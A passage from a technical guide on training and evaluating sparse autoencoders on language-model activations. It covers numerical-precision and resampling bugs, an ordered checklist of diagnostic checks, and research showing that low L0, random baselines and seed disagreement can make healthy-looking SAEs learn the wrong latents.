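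Any ordering fault in activations stored on disk affects every run that reads them in sequence. In *Memmap shuffling*, Lewington-pitsos (2024) proposed adding code to SAELens to shuffle the activations on disk.

Shuffling should happen after the language model has read each text in its normal order. Many pipelines pack unrelated texts into one block to save compute, and tokens in a later text can then attend to an earlier one. *Breaking the Block* argues that this harms SAEs trained on instruction-tuned models. Its alternative, which processes the data sequentially, reduced the log-scaled MSE from 5.20 to 0.65. The method also uses training data closer to what such models normally see, so packing may not explain the whole difference.

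### Low-precision arithmetic

Decode Research warns that SAEs are often hard to train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, but doesn't know why. Rounding is a likely reason. Near 0.02, a typical size for a decoder entry, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An Adam step of 0.00005 is less than half that gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Smaller weights can still move, so the loss falls for a while and then flattens early, much as it does with a bad learning rate.

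Large activations also lose precision in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. The other common 16-bit format, float16, is more precise but overflows above 65,504, so squaring an error of 256 gives infinity.

The language model can usually run in 16 bits while the SAE's weights stay in 32, as in OpenMOSS's example. One test for a precision fault is to train two copies of the SAE from the same checkpoint on the same batches for a thousand steps, one entirely in 32 bits, and compare their losses.

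Small numerical differences between implementations or devices are normal. OpenMOSS notes that TransformerLens, a library for extracting activations, reimplements each model and so produces slightly different values from the original code. In a TopK SAE, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied latents fires. A user of EleutherAI's sparsify library, then called sae, reported different encoder values for the same input on a CPU and a GPU, in an issue listed in Ecosyste.ms' *eleutherai/sae issues and pull requests* from around late 2024. If the differences are large enough to change L0 or the reconstruction error, rounding is probably not the cause, and the saved weights and number formats need checking.

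### Resampling and dead-latent counters

Resampling code should clear Adam's running averages for the latents it replaces. Skipping this is mostly harmless if those latents have not fired for thousands of steps, since the averages have decayed by then. It matters more if the latents still fire. Ten steps after a latent fires, 35% of the momentum remains, and it pushes the new weights in a direction computed for the old ones.

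Clearing the wrong entries in Adam's running averages can be worse than clearing none. AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method* documents a function that takes the weight matrix, the latents to reset and the axis along which the matrix stores them. The encoder and decoder usually store latents along different axes, so using the same axis for both can disturb live latents. After a resampling step, the averages should be zero for replaced latents and unchanged for live ones. The new weights should also change at the next training step. If they don't, the code may have replaced the weight matrix with a copy that the optimiser doesn't update.

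Resampling at the wrong time may cause high-frequency latents. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* reports a spike of them in some later-layer SAEs. Without the spike, these SAEs would have had a much more reasonable L0. The developers suspected, with "very low confidence", that the timing of resampling caused it. Continuing the run without further resampling would show whether the spike fades.

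A reset rule can also stop working without an error message, as Nanda's did when the useless latents' frequencies drifted above its cutoff of 10⁻⁵. The logged number of resets would have fallen towards zero, as if the problem had been fixed. Plotting the frequency histogram at every reset shows whether the low-frequency peak has disappeared or only moved.

The opposite mistake is to label working latents as dead. If the Kempner Institute's one-batch rule triggered resampling, for example, the code would keep erasing rare latents before they could learn. Rounding can also make dense latents look rare, because a bfloat16 counter that goes up by one at a time stops at 256.

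A treatment for dead latents may do nothing because of a bug. Bloom first attributed a low dead count to ghost gradients, but the code applied a ReLU before the exponential, so any negative pre-activation became exactly 1, with no gradient to raise it. Later tests showed that the count was low mainly because the dictionary had also been made smaller at the same time. With the bug fixed, ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents. A short run with the treatment switched off would reveal this kind of error.

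### A good SAE that failed its evaluation

When a developer of dictionary_learning evaluated two of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, the L0 and L1 matched the published values but the language model's loss was much worse. The developer thought a bug was equally likely on either side.

Two smaller disagreements were easy to explain. Bloom's code hadn't subtracted the mean when calculating the variance, but correcting this changed little. The developer had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens, and a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample that small.

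The large disagreement took longer to explain. They considered padding tokens, the choice of dataset and activations from the wrong layer as possible causes. Bloom briefly suspected the handling of the decoder bias, because changing it made one of the developer's SAEs look normal, but the change didn't help most of the others. Logan Riggs, another researcher, then plotted the results by token position. The SAEs worked well for the first 128 tokens, the length used in training, and much worse after that. When the developer evaluated only the first 128 tokens, the results matched.

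The same plot for one of the developer's own SAEs, trained on a Pythia model with sequences of up to 128 tokens, showed no such drop. Commenters suspected GPT-2's position embeddings, which the model learns separately for each position. Bloom's SAEs had therefore not failed at their training task, but they would give poor results on longer texts.

Saving and loading can create similar false alarms. On 26 September 2025, Decode Research corrected how SAELens loads older TopK SAEs. On 10 October, it changed the evaluation function's default settings to match the command-line tool's. Saving an SAE's outputs on a fixed batch makes it easy to check that reloading or upgrading hasn't changed them.

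### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, since they can rule out whole groups of causes before another training run.

1. **Evaluate at step 0.** Plot activation sizes by dimension and position, and count the latents that never fire. Then run the evaluation code with the original activations in place of the SAE's output. The language model's loss should be exactly its normal loss, and loss recovered should be 1. With zeros it should be 0, and always outputting the mean should give a normalised MSE of 1. If any of these is wrong, the fault is in the evaluation code or the data.

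2. **Evaluate a published SAE.** This takes minutes and tests the evaluation code on an SAE with known results. The layer has to match exactly. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before each block, so comparing them with activations taken after the block shifts every result by one layer.

3. **Overfit one batch.** Set λ to zero and train repeatedly on the same few hundred activations. A ReLU SAE with at least 2d latents can copy any input exactly, using one latent for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part, so the error should approach zero. A TopK SAE should fall far below its usual error. If the loss stalls, likely causes are weights that aren't updating, rounding, or latents that started dead. This test can't detect poor shuffling or a bad λ.

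4. **Rerun a published configuration on GPT-2 small.** Bloom's recipe uses 24,576 latents, an L1 coefficient of 0.00008, a learning rate of 0.0004 and 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, and took about three hours. The table gives some of the results to aim for. GPT-2's normal loss on this data is about 3.3.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Live latents | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
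| 1 | 98.4% | 15 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 44 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

These are targets for reproduction, and they don't show that an SAE is excellent. A correct version of ghost gradients should leave fewer dead latents in the early layers. The coefficient only works with the same loss code. If the rerun matches, the training code works, and the original problem probably lies in the other model's activations or in the settings chosen for them.

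5. **Train on synthetic data with known features.** This needs little compute but the most work to set up. Generate random unit vectors as the features, add a few of them together with random strengths to make each input, and train an SAE on the result. Then find the closest decoder vector to each feature. If most cosine similarities are near 1, the SAE code can learn sparse features when the data suits it. If they aren't, even at a suitable L0, the fault is probably in the SAE code, since no language model is involved. Once the clean version works, you can add a suspected fault on purpose, such as making one input in 128 thirty times larger, and see whether the symptoms of the real run appear.

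## Runs that look healthy but learn the wrong latents

An SAE can finish with a smooth loss curve, few dead latents and good reconstruction even though most of its latents combine parts of several features. On synthetic data, researchers can check for this directly by comparing each latent with the features that generated the data. On a real language model, they have to rely on indirect tests, such as training the same SAE from several random seeds and comparing the latents.

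### How a low L0 makes latents mix features

The clearest demonstration is in *Sparse but Wrong*. Its smallest toy model has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents, the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. This SAE was initialized at the correct solution, so training moved it away. When feature 0 tended to be absent from inputs containing the other features, the same latents picked up a negative component of it.

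A short calculation shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose all features have strength 1, and feature A occurs on a share p of all inputs but on a share q of those that contain feature B. On the inputs with B, the SAE has room only for B's latent. If the decoder bias supplies the average amount of A, which is p, and B's latent adds a further amount c, the average squared error along A is

q(1 − p − c)² + (1 − q)(p + c)²

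The error is smallest at c = q − p. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.8, the best latent for B includes 0.4 of A, which halves the error from 0.32 to 0.16. The best c is negative if the two features occur together less often than chance and zero if they are independent. Mixing A into B's latent no longer reduces the error once the SAE has room to activate A's own latent whenever A is present.

Most pairs of topics rarely occur together in the text a language model processes. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter only because the two rarely co-occur. With a low enough L0, nearly every latent would contain many such components.

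A larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations, and an average input contains 11 of them. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 18, it mixed some features but still had many correct latents. At 5, the mixing affected every latent, especially those for the most common features. An L0 that was too low did more damage than one that was too high, although practitioners usually worry about setting it too high.

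### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an MSE of 2.73. The researchers also built an SAE whose encoder and decoder contained the true features, and at the same L0 its MSE was 4.88. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although their latents hardly resembled those features.

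This undermines the standard practice of plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the SAE design that reconstructs better at the same L0. In the toy model, the trained SAEs reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary at every L0 below 11. Below the true L0, researchers using this comparison would therefore reject a training method that found exactly the right features. The problem disappears at the true L0 and above, where the true dictionary can reconstruct the toy data almost perfectly, but nobody knows the true L0 for a real model.

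In August 2024, Anthropic made a different assumption, that a lower evaluation loss (reconstruction plus sparsity) means better latents. It described this as a "strong prior" from earlier experiments and used it to choose among possible measures of interpretability. In one measure it kept, Claude 3 Haiku is given the examples that activate a latent most strongly, along with two nearly identical sentences, and predicts which sentence activates the latent. Because Anthropic selected measures that improved as the loss fell, their agreement with the loss is not independent evidence that a lower loss means better latents.

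The two positions may still be compatible. When choosing the measures, Anthropic varied the number of latents and the length of training, and increasing either could improve the latents even if L0 is too low throughout. Anthropic also didn't trust the plot of L0 against MSE on its own. Several new SAE designs had better curves than ordinary ReLU SAEs, but the team wasn't sure they were real improvements until the designs also scored better on the interpretability measures.

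### The decoder projection score

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a score for finding the right L0 without knowing the true features. For an SAE with m latents and a batch of b inputs:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from each input and take the dot product of the result with every decoder vector. This gives b × m projections.
2. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest.
3. Take the value at position n × b. This is the n-th decoder projection score, s_n.

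If each latent represents a single feature, most decoder vectors should be nearly perpendicular to any given input, with projections close to zero, because the input doesn't contain their features. If the latents mix many features, an arbitrary input will contain parts of most of them, and the projections spread out. A lower s_n therefore suggests that the latents mix fewer features.

In an invented example with two inputs and four latents, n = 2 selects the fourth-largest of the eight projections. A clean dictionary might give projections of 3.1, 2.9, 0.2, 0.1 and four values at or below zero, so s_2 is 0.1. A mixed dictionary might instead give 3.3, 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and four negative values, which raises s_2 to 0.9.

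The value of n has to exceed any plausible L0, so that the score measures latents that should be inactive. It should also stay below about m/2, and values near m/2 worked best on language models. In the 50-feature toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 with both n = 12 and n = 18. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, which can be computed from the weights alone, was also lowest at that L0.

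The language-model tests used SAEs with 32,768 latents. The researchers compared the score with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a property of the text from only a few latents. In each sweep, the score rose sharply at low L0. The table gives the L0 at the elbow, just before that rise.

| Model and layer | SAE type | Elbow | Where the score was lowest |
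|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | about 200 | clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | about 200 | in a long, shallow stretch beyond the elbow |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 200–250 | 200–250 for every n tested |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 200–250 | clear minimum only at n = 16,000 |

Probing performance peaked near the elbow. Most of the public SAEs the researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they concluded that commonly used L0 values are too low. The agreement between two quite different measures is encouraging, but it was found in only three layers of two small models. Probing also tests only properties that people thought to label.

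An earlier Google DeepMind experiment also supports training at a higher L0. The team took the dictionaries of SAEs trained with different L1 penalties, discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose the latent values for each input, so they could test every dictionary at any L0. On a one-layer model, the dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 recovered the most loss, even when the algorithm could use only a few latents.

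That result supports the practical advice but doesn't fit the toy model well. In the toy model, dictionaries trained at a low L0 reconstruct better at that L0 because they mix features, so Google DeepMind's sparsest dictionaries should have had an advantage at low L0, but they didn't. However, the two results use different measures (MSE and loss recovered), and a strong L1 penalty may have harmed the sparser dictionaries in other ways.

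### Limits of the score

Finding a good L0 with this score requires training SAEs at several L0 values and comparing their scores. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the score. This worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The score takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, and it is nearly flat just above the right value, so the adjustment can easily overshoot and make L0 too low. An SAE may not recover from a period of training at too low an L0.

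The minimum can also be ambiguous. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the lowest score occurs at a higher L0 than the elbow, where probing results were best. The researchers recommend using the elbow, but locating it takes judgment and is less precise than finding a minimum. The score is most useful for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low.

There may not be a single correct L0. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the projections of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 clustered even more tightly around zero than at an L0 of 200, but a large group also appeared above 10. The researchers suspect that some latents became purer while others began to mix features. BatchTopK's single cutoff may be too strict for some latents and too loose for others.

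JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent may help. In the 50-feature toy model, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's 2025 recipe settled near the correct L0 of 11 over a wide range of λ. If L0 barely changes over part of a λ sweep but responds normally elsewhere, the plateau may be a sign of the right L0 rather than a fault. The paper shows this plateau only on toy data. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs kept much more of their probing performance than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, which is consistent with better thresholds but doesn't show that L0 settles near the right value on its own.

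### Scores on data with known features

The SynthSAEBench data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is a more realistic test. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. About two thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only when a more general one is present. An average input contains 34 features. The team trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each, and scored the latents in two ways:

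- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities.
- **F1** treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches.

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to separate. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no setting gave nearly perfect latents.

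In two of the experiments, reconstruction improved while latent quality got worse. Making the features more strongly correlated raised the explained variance but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if the SAEs were mixing correlated features. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs but lowered their MCC and F1. Both changes would look like improvements in a training log that contains only reconstruction metrics.

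A low L0 can't explain all of this shortfall, because an SAE with 4,096 latents has to leave out or combine many of the 16,384 features at any L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They acknowledge that nobody knows how correlated or hierarchical a language model's features are.

An SAE can learn the wrong latents even with the correct L0 and enough latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the true L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, yet it explained about 67% of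 the variance.

With a more realistic spread of feature frequencies, all the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, and almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common. This is a harsh test, because there are 32 features per dimension. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features produce interference of roughly 0.45 along any other feature's direction. The features in the 50-feature toy model don't interfere.

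Korznikov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, but TopK came first in feature recovery and Matryoshka last, which conflicts with the original ranking. The SAEs with better reconstruction mostly had better recovery too, so the two measures don't always diverge. They used the settings from their own toy experiment, and differences in training probably explain at least part of the conflict. One benchmark's ranking of architectures is therefore weak evidence about which to use.

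### SAEs with random parts

On a real model, one can ask how well an SAE scores if it is prevented from learning. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors never change, but the thresholds and the decoder do.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.

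The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving others intact. The frozen decoder's starting vectors follow the covariance of the activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
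|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires, were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. A good score on any of these tests alone is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

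The paper's summary that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In its own significance tests, which used only three seeds per setting, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The team describes its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

The frozen baselines are also partly trained. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the encoder trains normally, and probing uses only the latent values it produces. In a soft-frozen SAE, the decoder can also move considerably. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so a soft-frozen latent can point partly along a real feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31,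 but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this extra freedom doesn't account for most of the score.

The loss can flatten before the dictionary has settled. After 5% of training in one JumpReLU run from the same paper, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. Logging each decoder vector's cosine similarity with its starting value takes little compute and shows whether the directions are still changing.

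### SAEs trained on random models

A different control trains a normal SAE on a randomised language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared them with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Some of the copies kept the original token embeddings.

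For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 latents and used them to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially large ones, and so were the reconstruction metrics. As a further control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. Scores then fell to around chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

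The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over distinct tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the random models, entropy tended to be low at every layer, meaning that many latents responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features.

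This helps explain the high scores. A random network still carries information about which token it received, and a latent that detects the word "often" is easy to explain. The explanation is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score can't show whether SAEs find anything more in trained models. Their results suggest checking that entropy rises with depth when SAEs cover several layers of a model.

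### Agreement between seeds

If an SAE finds the model's real features, another SAE that differs only in its random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by matching the latents of two such SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

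Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents. Some unshared latents had good explanations, so a single SAE misses some interpretable latents that another seed would find.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of individual latents by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recording how often each latent reappeared in other SAEs. A latent reappears in another SAE if that SAE has a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares several SAE types with 16,384 latents at the same layer.

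| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores fail to do. When the team repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automated explanations could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

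Unstable latents can still capture real structure, since the subspaces they span reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic features. Features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while features outside it almost always reappeared. Each SAE had found the plane but split it into different directions. Low agreement may therefore mean that there is no unique set of directions to find, and comparing subspaces as well as individual latents helps distinguish this from a bad run.

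Training several SAEs to measure stability takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. Given a stable and an unstable latent, the prediction ranks them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. Combining SAEs from different seeds can also improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from there. The resulting SAE was more stable and had almost the usual explained variance.

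High agreement between runs can be misleading if they share starting weights. Brzozowski and Chung report that the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie their dictionaries to the training data, came from shared initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, which may have inflated the agreement measured in an earlier comparison between layers. This effect could be large because decoder vectors can stay close to their starting directions for much of training.

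Agreement between independent seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right either. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, a low L0 makes latents mix features according to correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed. Several SAEs could therefore agree closely on wrong latents. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most stable in the table, but nobody has shown that their latents are the most accurate.

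The seed results also raise some doubt about a correct L0 near 200. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per input and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. This doesn't directly contradict an L0 near 200, because the correct L0 can differ between models and the study tested nothing between 128 and 256. The drop at 256 does fit the toy result that an L0 above the true value allows many degenerate solutions, since different seeds could reach different ones. If that explains the drop, disagreement between seeds is better at detecting an L0 that is too high, and the decoder projection score is better at detecting one that is too low.
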